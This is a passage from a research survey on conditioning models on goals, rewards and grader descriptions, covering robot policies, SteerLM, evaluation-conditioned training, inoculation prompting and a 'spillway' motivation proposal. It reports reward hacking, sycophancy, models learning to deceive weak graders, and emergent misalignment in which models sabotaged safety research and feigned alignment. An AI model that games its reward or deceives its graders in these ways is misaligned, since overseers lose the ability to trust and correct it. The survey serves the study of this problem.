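Some of these edits probably change the network's information about the maze more than its goal. Editing channel 55 is like moving the cheese, and subtracting the cheese vector is like hiding it. The corner vector comes closer to changing the balance between two goals. None of the edits gave the mouse a goal it had not already learned, whereas a person can give an XLand agent a new formula. Mini and colleagues also had to find the channels by eye and tune the size of the edit by hand, which would be much harder if the goal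 were not a visible object in a known place.

### Swapping the objective and keeping the scene

A reward-conditioned policy makes this search unnecessary, provided that the network uses its specification. The robot controllers and XLand agents did well when researchers changed only the specification, but many robots that take instructions in English don't do well when only the instruction changes.

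These robots use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. VLAs learn mainly by imitating demonstrations. The instruction names a task, not a reward function, but it is still a stated objective that the network could ignore. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that the models had been trained on, and then tested them in the same scenes with instructions for other feasible tasks.

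| Model | Practised task, with instruction | Practised task, no instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the practised task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π₀.₅ | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

These robots often carried out the practised task competently when asked to do something else, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. When the researchers removed the object involved in the practised task in one group of tests, average success on the same new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. This suggests the robots had failed partly because they kept doing the practised task, not only because they lacked the skill for the new one.

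Fang and colleagues trace this to training data in which each scene came with only a few tasks, so a model could often tell what to do from the image alone. In the part of LIBERO where several tasks share one scene, no model succeeded more than 10.2% of the time without an instruction. Varying the objective in training therefore helps only if the model cannot infer the objective from the rest of the input.

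For the same reason, a good benchmark score does not show that a robot uses its instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of trials across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket did almost the same thing when its instruction was "xxx". When the dressing was missing, it grasped at the empty spot.

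Fang and colleagues partly correct this without changing the original model. They compute one action from the image and instruction together and another from the image alone, then exaggerate the difference:

action = a_image + ω × (a_both − a_image)

If the image alone would move the gripper 10 cm to the left, and adding the instruction reduces this to 6 cm, then setting ω = 3 moves the gripper 2 cm to the right. Using a separately trained image-only model for a_image, the method raised π₀.₅'s success on new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%, so most attempts still failed. It also reduced the rate at which π₀.₅ did the practised task to 36.2%. Like the cheese vector, this method steers by subtracting one run of a network from another.

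Swap tests can also show that a policy depends on its input. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that receives a learned direction towards its goal. With its trained policy frozen, the robot reached the goal in 45.8% of trials with the correct direction and 0.2% with the direction reversed. However, a meaningless input could also ruin performance, so testers should measure success at the new objective too, as Fang and colleagues do.

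Even when an agent's behaviour changes in the right direction, the result can be misleading. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes robots that ignore their instruction from robots that use it to retrieve a familiar movement. The second kind would pass a swap test if every object stayed in its usual place, but testers can detect it by moving the objects as well.

### How training can weaken the goal input

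*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) shows another way a network can learn to neglect its goal. The policies it studies receive a target state and learn from recorded behaviour. The training algorithm picks a state that the recorded agent reached later and treats it as the agent's goal.

Training encourages the network to use the goal only if the goal helps predict the action. Zhou and colleagues measure this as I(A; G | S), the information that the goal G gives about the action A once the state S is known. Suppose the recordings show a robot putting away three objects in random order. If the goal is the scene just after the first object is put away, it shows which object to pick up now, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information. The final scene, with everything put away, gives no information about which object comes first. The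 researchers prove that, under standard assumptions about the recordings, this information never increases as the goal moves further into the future.

To test the effect on behaviour, the researchers had a perfect planner break each task into nearby goals. Policies trained by imitation were much worse at reaching these goals when their training had included more distant ones, while policies trained with RL declined less. The researchers also measured how much a small change to the goal or the state affected the chosen action. Training on distant goals made the action less sensitive to the goal relative to the state. Training policies to match the sensitivities of a policy that had seen only nearby goals improved performance across a suite of 16 environments.

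The same could happen with reward weights if most settings call for the same action, but nobody appears to have measured it. Sensitivity to small changes in the weights would also be an incomplete test, because the trotting robot should change gait at only one ratio of its weights, and a small change should usually leave its gait unchanged.

### Probing for the objective inside the network

Researchers can also look for the objective in the network's inner layers, often with a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the activations. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that probes on the deeper layers of a network identified an agent's current subgoal with about 50% accuracy. The network had been trained on recorded behaviour in which the subgoals were not labelled.

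However, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) reviews work showing that a successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information. A better test is *patching*, which copies activations from a run with one objective into a run with another, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese channels.

*STAGE* (2026) illustrates the difference with OpenVLA, a robot model. A probe could read the target object from the model's activations. The researchers then used 100 pairs of prompts with different targets, patching one layer's activations from one prompt into the other. This moved the robot's action towards the new target's action in only 37% of cases, and the average distance from that action rose slightly, from 1.290 to 1.344. The researchers call this a preliminary check and warn that it does not prove the model ignores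 the information. Patching a single layer may not be enough.

A language model navigating a maze written out as text gave similar results. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained probes that could roughly decode the goal square's location from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. But patching those activations changed the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The layer where probes read a plan most accurately may also be the wrong one to edit. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one box-pushing agent's plans were especially easy to change at its lowest layer, although probes read them more accurately at later layers.

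The strongest evidence of this kind comes from a model that writes code. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave it a list of subtasks, such as checking whether any word is a palindrome. They found that the output of 122 attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier text, represents the next subtask. They copied this output from a Python program into a C++ program, using a position a few tokens before the subtask began. The model then wrote at least part of the same operation in C++ about 87% of the time, as judged by another language model.

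The researchers could also redirect the model halfway through a subtask by controlling what these heads retrieved from the prompt. They propose that the model repeatedly retrieves its goal from the prompt as it writes. This is a referenced goal, and the evidence for it comes from inside the network as well as from its behaviour. As in the maze network, the representation has backups. The model could still do the subtask when only these 122 heads had access to its description, and also when only these heads lost access. Performance dropped sharply only when 250 heads lost access.

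### Looking for a second goal

Testers can check whether an agent that uses its specification also has an internalised goal by offering it something it learned to value earlier alongside what the specification now requests.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) did part of this with agents that receive no specification. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then placed the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. Agents still favoured features of their first target after the second stage, even when the second target lacked those features. Brown and Young also gave each object a score and assumed that the chance of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their scores. This model correctly predicted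 the more popular object in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

The same approach could separate a reward-conditioned policy's fixed preference from its response to the specification. Suppose the two simply add:

log-odds of choosing A = b + c when the specification requests A
log-odds of choosing A = b − c when it requests B

If the agent chooses A 95% of the time when people request A and 30% of the time when they request B, the log-odds are 2.94 and −0.85. This gives c = 1.90 and b = 1.05. The agent responds to the specification (c), but it also has a leftover preference for A (b), which would lead it to choose A 74% of the time if the specification had no effect.

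Arghal and colleagues found a leftover preference of this kind in their language model. In mazes with a key but no door to open, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt does not always override this association.

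*Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) comes closest to a full test on an RL agent. In its simple environment, people could request some goals through an explicit input but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no apparent reason. As a tentative explanation, Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment act as a second, unintended goal input. Similarly, distances in the maze helped to predict whether the mouse went for the cheese.

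Nobody appears to have combined these tests on a policy that takes reward weights or a reward function. The only evidence that the robot controllers use their weights is their behaviour, which would not reveal an internalised goal that agrees with every setting tried so far.

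## Language models told how their answers will be scored

A language model needs no special input for a reward specification, because people can write one into its prompt. But the model may ignore the specification, as many robots ignore a new instruction, unless it has been trained to use it. Some developers train the model to write each answer from a prompt that includes that answer's scores. Others change the grader from one training example to the next and describe each grader in the prompt.

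### Requesting scores

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores as the reward. Users cannot later change what the reward model favoured. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, replaced the RL with supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, and included the answers' ratings. Their method has four steps:

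1. A scoring model learns to predict people's ratings of an answer for seven attributes, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 9.
2. The scoring model rates the answers in larger collections of conversations.
3. A second model learns to write each answer, given the question and the answer's ratings.
4. The second model writes new answers to requests for top quality. The scoring model rates them, and the second model trains on them with the ratings they actually received.

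In use, people write the ratings they want. A request for a good, serious answer looks like this, apart from some formatting marks:

```
What's a good way to spend a day?
quality:9,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:9,not_appropriate:0
```

With the humour rating at 3 or below, the model gave a long list of activities. At 6 it added a reminder to brush your teeth, and at 9 it replied, "By spending it with you, of course!" When asked for a joke, it told one at 9, but at 6 or below it falsely claimed not to know any.

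These ratings work like the separate returns that users request from Pareto Conditioned Networks.

The ratings also improved the answers. GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions, and a model finetuned without ratings got 79.7% of ChatGPT 3.5's score. Including people's ratings raised this to 96.2%, and the full method reached 104.2%. The training conversations contained both good and bad answers, and a model trained without the ratings learns to imitate both. Nauman and colleagues' robots did worse for a similar reason when the network was not given its reward weights. GPT-4 tends to give long answers higher scores, and SteerLM's were about 60% longer than ChatGPT's, but human raters also preferred SteerLM.

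Dong and colleagues tested steering on the opening messages of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke bad behaviour. They varied the requested toxicity and scored the replies with Perspective, an automatic classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1.

| Requested toxicity | Average measured toxicity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

Measured toxicity rose with every increase in the setting, so the rank correlation that de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose would be 1. But the total change was small, and more than half of it came between settings 0 and 3. People can predict from the setting whether replies will become more or less toxic, but not how toxic they will be.

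*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that SteerLM's training does not explicitly make answers match the requested ratings. It describes a revised version, SteerLM 2.0, which samples several answers to each question and trains the model towards the mixture of answers that the scoring model implies. If x is the question, y an answer and a the requested ratings, Bayes' rule gives this mixture as

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x)

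Suppose a language model gives a long answer 80% of the time and a short one 20% of the time. The scoring model assigns a 10% probability to the long answer deserving a verbosity rating of 1, and a 90% probability to the short one deserving it. If someone requests a rating of 1, the two answers get weights of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The language model should therefore give the short answer 69% of the time.

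Requesting scores can also make the text less natural. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) trained its own version of SteerLM, which drifted far from the model it started from. Its text had very high perplexity, meaning that an ordinary language model would give it a very low probability. Models trained on written comments instead of scores stayed much closer to their starting point.

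### Turning weights into requested scores

Users may know how much they care about each quality without knowing what score to ask for. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, let them give weights, which a formula converts into requested scores. With N rewards and weights that add up to 1, the requested score for reward i is

r_max, if wᵢ ≥ 1/N
N × wᵢ × (r_max − r_min) + r_min, if wᵢ < 1/N

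where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest scores for that reward in the training data.

Suppose a user gives harmlessness a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3, and both scores range from −2 to 2. The formula requests 2 for harmlessness and 2 × 0.3 × 4 − 2 = 0.4 for helpfulness. If R1 stands for harmlessness and R2 for helpfulness, the prompt is roughly

```
How do I get rid of a wasps' nest? R1 2.0 R2 0.4
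```

A simpler formula would spread the weights evenly over the range, giving requested scores of 0.8 and −0.8. Yang and colleagues found that this worked less well, probably because the requested score is mediocre even for the quality the user cares about most.

Training resembles SteerLM's, and existing reward models supply the scores. Few answers in the original data scored highly on several rewards at once, so the researchers had the model write 20,000 more. They usually asked it for the maximum score on every reward but one, and kept only answers that reached roughly the top 30% on at least one reward.

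Rewards-in-Context was tested on Llama 2 7B, trading harmlessness against helpfulness and humour against helpfulness. In both cases it achieved better combinations of scores than two alternatives that use RL. One alternative, multi-objective RLHF, trains a separate model for each set of reward weights. The other, Rewarded Soups, trains one model for each reward, then averages the models' parameters according to the user's reward weights. For five sets of weights on two rewards, multi-objective RLHF took 1,477 GPU-hours, Rewarded Soups took 623 and Rewards-in-Context took 153.

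The method also did well at summarising Reddit posts. The original Llama model wrote faithful summaries that people did not much like. Ordinary finetuning made them more likeable but less faithful, and the RL methods, which started from the finetuned model, struggled to restore the lost faithfulness. Rewards-in-Context restored it while also improving the other scores.

The methods differ in who or what receives the weights:

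| Method | What people choose | What the model reads besides the question |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | Desired scores | Desired scores |
| Rewards-in-Context | Weights | Desired scores calculated from the weights |
| Multi-objective RLHF | Weights, before training | Nothing |
| Rewarded Soups | Weights, after training | Nothing |
| Robot controllers such as RCRL | Weights | Weights |

None of the four language-model methods gives the model the weights themselves. This matters when two qualities do not conflict. If someone asks for the capital of France, a fully helpful answer is also harmless, so a model that maximised the weighted reward would give that answer whatever the weights. A model that reads a request for 0.4 on helpfulness may give a needlessly poor answer, because the formula that sets the request doesn't take the question into account. Yang and colleagues suggest, as future work,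 adapting the request to the context.

The requested scores also predict the answer poorly. With equal weights, the formula sets both requested scores to the maximum, even when no answer can achieve both. The model then has to compromise, and the prompt does not show how it will do so.

Both papers warn that a user could request harmful answers. Dong and colleagues suggest letting most users change only some of the attributes.

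More recent methods often steer similar qualities without scores in the prompt. *ORBIT* (2026) edits a model's activations, much as Mini and colleagues did with their maze network, and needs no further training. In one test, the goal is to make answers more helpful, more coherent and shorter at once, using ratings from *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset NVIDIA built for SteerLM. The test measures success by the share of these qualities that improve, which does not show whether the answer reached a particular level. *Steerable by Design* (2026) compares a model that learns to take steering signals during pretraining with two alternatives, both finetuned on the same 361,018 conversations. One alternative has a SteerLM-style list of attributes in the prompt, and the other has an instruction in words.

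### Describing a different grader each time

A request for a high score cannot correct a grader that gives high scores to bad answers. If a reward model favours flattery, asking for a quality of 9 will produce flattery. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to avoid this by describing the grader to the model. Evaluation-conditioned training (ECT) works as follows:

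1. The designers vary the grader, or the standard it applies, across training examples.
2. They put a description of the grader, called an evaluation label, in each prompt.
3. They train the model on answers that this grader favours, or use its scores as the reward for RL.
4. In use, they replace the label with a description of a better grader than any they trained with.

Varying the grader makes the label useful. If one grader rewards agreement and another rewards honesty, a model that ignores the label cannot get the highest possible score from both.

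In one of their two experiments, Harris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to check simple sums. The prompt might say that a user got 8 for 3 + 4, and the model had to reply that the user was correct or incorrect. The reward depended on the grader's suggestibility, s:

| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

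During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the label showed it as a percentage of 1.5, so the labels ran from 33% to 100%. When a user's answer is wrong, correcting the user scores higher if the label is below about 67%, and agreeing scores higher if it is above that. For example, a label of 50% means s is 0.75, so the model should correct the user to score higher, while a label of 80% means s is 1.2, so it should agree.

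Using the label could raise the model's average reward by only about 6%. Half the users' answers were wrong, so a model that always told the truth would have earned 1.0625 on average, as would one that always agreed with the user. A model that used the label to choose the better reply each time would have earned 1.125. These figures leave out a bonus that Harris and colleagues added to keep the model trying both replies. *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, an earlier account of the project, reports that the experiment needed a large bonus of this kind to keep the model from learning to ignore the label. The experiment also depended on careful tuning and on details such as printing the label in bold.

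After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, a value the model had never seen. The model then agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, averaged over nine training runs. The rate was 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with randomly shuffled labels. Before training, it was 47.4%. In six of the nine runs the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it remained sycophantic.

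In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues used supervised finetuning to train Llama-3.1-8B on political writing aimed at four kinds of grader, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Under a progressive label, for instance, the training data contained strong answers to progressive prompts and weak answers to conservative ones. The researchers then gave the model a new label, "UNBIASED", and pairs of prompts asking for opposite sides of an issue. Another language model judged whether the first model's answers treated the two sides equally.

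It did so in 64.8% of the pairs, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. However, the original Llama model scored 82.0% when the researchers told it to be unbiased. A commenter on the earlier account objected that ECT only recovered an ability that finetuning on biased text had destroyed. The reply accepted this and explained that the experiment imitates a situation where developers must train a model but have only biased data. The original model also refused requests more often, so it was not better in every way.

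The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, is closely related to the model that wrote the training answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and may have favoured Sonnet's style. Harris and colleagues therefore treat the results as showing only the direction of the effect. The shuffled labels are also an imperfect control, because random labels teach a model to ignore labels. A model trained on the biased answers without labels might have responded better to a request to be unbiased.

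### A grader that nobody could afford

When the model is in use, the label can describe a grader that would be impractical to run. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* gives the example of a person who spends 100,000 hours reviewing an answer, which is about 50 years of full-time work. Nobody has to do the review. The hope is that the model will write the answer such a reviewer would reward.

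Neither experiment tests this very well. In the arithmetic task, telling the truth was already the best policy for every training label from 33% to 67%. A label of 0% calls for the same replies, so the model only had to keep doing what it had learned at the lower end of the range. Success at 0% is also less surprising because the researchers chose which version of each trained model to keep partly by testing it at 17%, a label they had left out of training.

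In the political task, the new label lies between the old ones. Suppose we measure how much better a model's answers to progressive prompts are than its answers to conservative ones, and the difference is 4 points under the strongest progressive label, 2 under the moderate one, and −2 and −4 under the conservative labels. An unbiased grader would want a difference of 0, the middle of this range. The researchers reply that they are interpolating between left and right but extrapolating from more bias to less. This is reasonable, but a model could pass the test by averaging what it had learned about the two sides. That method would not work for predicting the preferences of a reviewer who had 100,000 hours from those of reviewers who had one.

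Consider a model that writes code for reviewers who have ten minutes, one hour or ten hours. Two rules would earn it the same reward throughout training:

- fix every error that the described reviewer would find
- fix every error that the described reviewer would find, except those that take more than ten hours to find

The R and R′ problem also arises here, with graders in place of goals. The rules differ only for reviewers with more than ten hours, and the proposed reviewer has 100,000. A language model has learned what "100,000 hours" means, which makes the first rule more plausible than it would be for a network trained only on rewards, but the model still might not act on that meaning.

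The model might also fail to take the label at face value. It could learn to use labels as clues to which real grader will score its answers, and infer that no real grader would spend 50 years on one. Harris and colleagues expect the model to take the label at face value to some extent, because it is uncertain how its answers will be scored and the label is evidence about that. They are unsure how serious this problem is. Even if they are right, the model might respond only as though the reviewer had been unusually careful.

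A model that believes the label must still predict what the reviewer would find. ECT assumes that capable models have useful knowledge that ordinary training does not teach them to use, and Harris and colleagues cite evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. A model that has noticed an error in its code could use this knowledge to fix it. But describing a better reviewer will not reveal a kind of error that neither the model nor any training reviewer can recognise.

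Weaknesses that all the training graders share are another difficulty. Suppose every reviewer gives higher marks to confident answers, and the labels mention only how long each reviewer has. The model would have good reason to expect the 100,000-hour reviewer to like confident answers too. Harris and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that describing feedback accurately is easier than giving perfect feedback. That is plausible for flaws the designers know about and can mention in the labels, but not for flaws they haven't noticed.

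Developers could test the method on a smaller gap by training a model with reviewers who have up to an hour, then telling it that a ten-hour reviewer will score its answers, and paying a few people to do the ten-hour reviews. The earlier account proposes a similar test for code, with AI models of different sizes or thinking times as graders. Success would not prove that the method works for a 100,000-hour reviewer, but failure would be strong evidence that it doesn't.

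ECT also teaches the model how to satisfy weak graders. In the arithmetic experiment, the model was rewarded for agreeing with more wrong answers when the label described a more suggestible grader, and it learned to do so. The same commenter warned that this could make a model better at deceiving weak graders while it behaves well under strong ones. A user who could edit the label could then deliberately trigger the bad behaviour. The model might also work out who is really grading it and ignore the label.

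### Principles that only the grader reads

*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the designers' written principles to the reward model but not to the policy being trained. The reward model scores each answer after reading the user's prompt, the answer and a few principles, such as a rule that answers should be concise.

To train the reward model, Sun and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of answers under one principle at a time. They then combined several principles and used the one with the largest score difference to decide which answer was better. If answer A scores 0.4 higher on conciseness and answer B scores 1.5 higher on honesty, the reward model learns to prefer B when given both principles. They also reversed some of the principles at random, so that the reward model had to take their wording into account and could learn to follow prohibitions.

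This is similar to ECT, except that the grader is the model that learns to follow changing instructions. During RL, the grader received three randomly chosen principles for each prompt. The policy could not see which ones, so it had to learn to give answers that did well across the full set of principles. People can edit the principles to get different behaviour, but they then have to retrain the policy. By the definitions used here, the policy has no reward access, and its goal is internalised.

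The policy still found ways to game its reward. It gave general advice in place of concrete solutions, praised its own answers and added unnecessary lessons, such as extra worked examples after a maths problem. Sun and colleagues wrote a new principle for each habit, instructing the reward model to penalise it, and they report that this worked very well. They did not need to collect new human preferences or retrain the reward model. The policy had no access to its reward function, so the experiment does not show whether reading the principles would have made it game its reward more or less.

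The finished assistant, Dromedary-2, scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.9 for Meta's Llama 2 chat model of the same size. Meta trained its model with more than a million human comparisons, while Sun and colleagues used 31 written principles and six example conversations. This is good evidence that a grader can turn written principles into useful training, although the two models also differed in other ways.

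### Rubrics and comments during training

Some newer graders write their criteria only after they have seen the answers. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) does this because a trained model's answers to the same question become close in quality, and a general grader may give them almost the same score. If training moves a share δ of the model's probability from answer B to answer A, the average score changes by

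δ × (score of A − score of B)

With δ = 0.1 and scores of 0.82 and 0.80, the gain is only 0.002. The grader therefore writes weighted yes-or-no criteria for each set of answers, to bring out the differences between them. If these criteria separate the scores by 0.3, the gain is 0.03. In experiments with 8-billion-parameter models, this method trained the policy better than a 70-billion-parameter reward model or a fixed rubric from a 235-billion-parameter model.

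Because these criteria depend on the answers, the policy cannot read them before it writes. To steer a model with a rubric, developers have to write at least part of it in advance, and may lose some of this precision.

A model can also read criticism between two attempts. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a judge scores a draft and comments on it, and the model then writes a second answer with the comments in its prompt. The main aim of training is to use the improved answers to teach the model to do better without comments, though it is separately rewarded for using comments well. If this succeeds, the criticism has changed the model's weights, and users will have no comments in the prompt to read or edit.

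## Telling a model that its score is already at the maximum

In evaluation-conditioned training, developers describe a better grader to the deployed model. Two other methods keep the flawed grader and try to control what the model learns from it. In *inoculation prompting*, developers give the model permission to reward hack during training and withdraw it afterwards. *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, a 2026 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes training the model to want a high score, then telling the deployed model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does.

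### Permission to hack

Suppose a coding problem comes with a faulty test that no correct program can pass. RL will reward only programs that cheat. Inoculation prompting leaves the test as it is and adds an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly asks the model to cheat. As the AI company Anthropic describes the method, prompts omit this instruction when the model is used after training.

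In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned a model on Spanish answers written in all capitals, and added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts. Without that instruction after training, the model wrote in capitals but answered in English. The instruction had already made the model answer in Spanish, so training put little pressure on it to answer in Spanish without the instruction.

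In RL, the same effect shows up in the size of the updates. A common algorithm for language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and compares their rewards:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If the model hacks the test in one answer from a group of eight, and that answer gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the hack has an advantage of 2.65 and training reinforces it strongly. If the instruction has already led the model to hack in all eight, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and training changes nothing.

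The instruction may also change what hacking implies about the model. Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For instance, models finetuned to write insecure code without warning the user have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice. A common explanation is that the model's original training text links different kinds of bad behaviour. A model that hacks with permission is following instructions, so its hacking is weaker evidence that it is a bad assistant.

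*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found this kind of spread at Anthropic. Models that learned to hack coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) reports that inoculation prompting reduced the emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

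Attempts to repeat this on open models have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with incorrect tests. With inoculation prompts, it learned to hack but scored about the same on tests of misalignment as models that never learned to hack. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found no clear benefit in the smaller Olmo-7B, and on two of their tests, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts. But they had only one run per prompt, and their models did not become consistently misaligned even without inoculation, so inoculation had less misalignment to prevent.

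### Whether the hacking stops

A model can avoid emergent misalignment and still hack after developers withdraw permission. Redwood Research points to the benchmark Steering RL Training, which compares ways of preventing reward hacking in Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The model solves coding problems, and a loophole lets its programs interfere with their own grading. Before training, it exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of answers. After 200 training steps with the loophole and no intervention, it hacked in about 79% of answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also tried to use the loophole.

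Inoculation prompting gave very uneven results on this benchmark. Under ordinary prompts, the model hacked little after some training runs, but in others it learned to hack almost every time. The prompt that prevented the most hacking both described the loophole and asked the model to pass the tests, but it also harmed coding performance the most. Penalising every hack with a perfect detector kept hacking near 0% and left the model slightly better at coding than one trained without the loophole. Developers rarely have a perfect detector, but this result shows that a model could learn to code on this task without learning to hack.

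Specific instructions have worked well elsewhere too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an RL experiment in which two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were given a training instruction that explained the loophole. Both hacked in nearly 100% of training answers, but almost never after the instruction was removed. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that in supervised finetuning on hacked code, instructions unrelated to hacking did much worse than instructions encouraging it.

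However, developers have to know about the loophole to write such an instruction, and then they can usually fix it or penalise its use. They might still prefer inoculation if penalties would teach the model to hide its hacks from the detector, or if hacked answers contain other work worth learning from.

The change in behaviour may also have little to do with permission. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) shows that even an arbitrary fixed prompt in training can keep a learned trait from appearing without that prompt, because the model learns to behave one way when those words are present. This cannot be the whole explanation, because *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts requesting the bad trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did. In models with 6.9 billion parameters,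 strong inoculation cut it from about 7% to 0.3% or less.

A behaviour tied to certain words in training can return when a prompt contains similar words. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on data that can make it adopt Hitler's persona, and included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Afterwards, the persona almost never appeared without an instruction. It appeared nearly every time with the original instruction, and in a substantial share of answers with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". These experiments used supervised finetuning rather than RL. Conditions closer to Anthropic's RL, such as training on the model's own answers, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

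Even when the unwanted behaviour disappears, the desired one may not replace it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models that tend to affirm users' false claims about arithmetic and found that inoculation rarely led them to correct the user.

Redwood Research adds an objection specific to RL. The instruction recommends hacking in every training episode, so the model can earn just as much reward by ignoring the instruction and always hacking. Agents trained under one fixed reward specification had the same problem.

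### A desire that developers can satisfy

Redwood Research wants models to have a desire to score well on the current task, as the developers define scoring. This desire would be an outlet for training pressure from a flawed reward, much as a spillway safely releases excess water from a dam. When training rewards a hack, it would strengthen this desire rather than something more dangerous, such as a desire for power.

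The score is what the developers' scoring function would assign to the answer, and it does not have to be stored anywhere. Redwood Research compares a model that cares about this score to a student who cares about deserving a good grade and stays proud of an essay even if the teacher records the wrong mark. During training, the scoring function is the reward function. When the model is in use, the developers replace it with a function that gives every answer the maximum score of 1.

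We can write the intended motives as a sum:

value of an answer = A + λS

A measures how well the answer does what the user wants, S is its score from 0 to 1, and λ is the strength of the desire for score. Suppose λ is 3 and the problem has a faulty test:

| Answer | A | S in training | Value in training | Value when S is always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program that fails the faulty test | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
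| Hack | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The model hacks in training but writes the honest program in use. If all the tests are sound, an honest solution scores 1 and is worth 4 in both settings, so the model should not hack even in training.

The desire has to be *satiable*, meaning that developers can satisfy it fully without giving up much. A desire for a score that is capped at 1 meets this condition. A desire to influence how future models behave would not, because developers could satisfy it only by giving up some control. Redwood Research also expects a model that is easily satisfied to have less to gain from seizing power.

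The model must also believe its developers. Armstrong's utility indifference likewise removes a motive by making the relevant outcomes equally valuable, but it does so by editing the utility function directly, while here the developers only tell the model something. Suppose the model assigns probability p to the claim that its score is guaranteed, and otherwise expects the scoring used in training. The honest program is then worth 1 + 3p and the hack is worth 3, so the model is honest only if p is above 2/3. In general, p must exceed 1 − 1/λ. If training has strengthened the desire to λ = 100, the model must be more than 99% sure.

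Finally, the desire should be stable. A model that is safe at first might change its values through reflection, new information or an adversarial attack, and the guarantee would then no longer satisfy it. Redwood Research wants only the developers to be able to change these motives.

A model may not believe that its score is already at the maximum, because developers often deceive models in training, for example by inventing a user who needs help with a program. Redwood Research therefore proposes a "trusted information" field, a section of the prompt reserved for statements that are literally true. Developers would use it to state that the score is guaranteed or to describe a new scoring function. They could also occasionally invert the reward during training and announce the change in this field, so that a model that reads the field would earn more reward than one that hacks by habit. This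 would give the model a reason to use what it reads, as varied weights did for robot controllers and varied labels did for Harris and colleagues' models.

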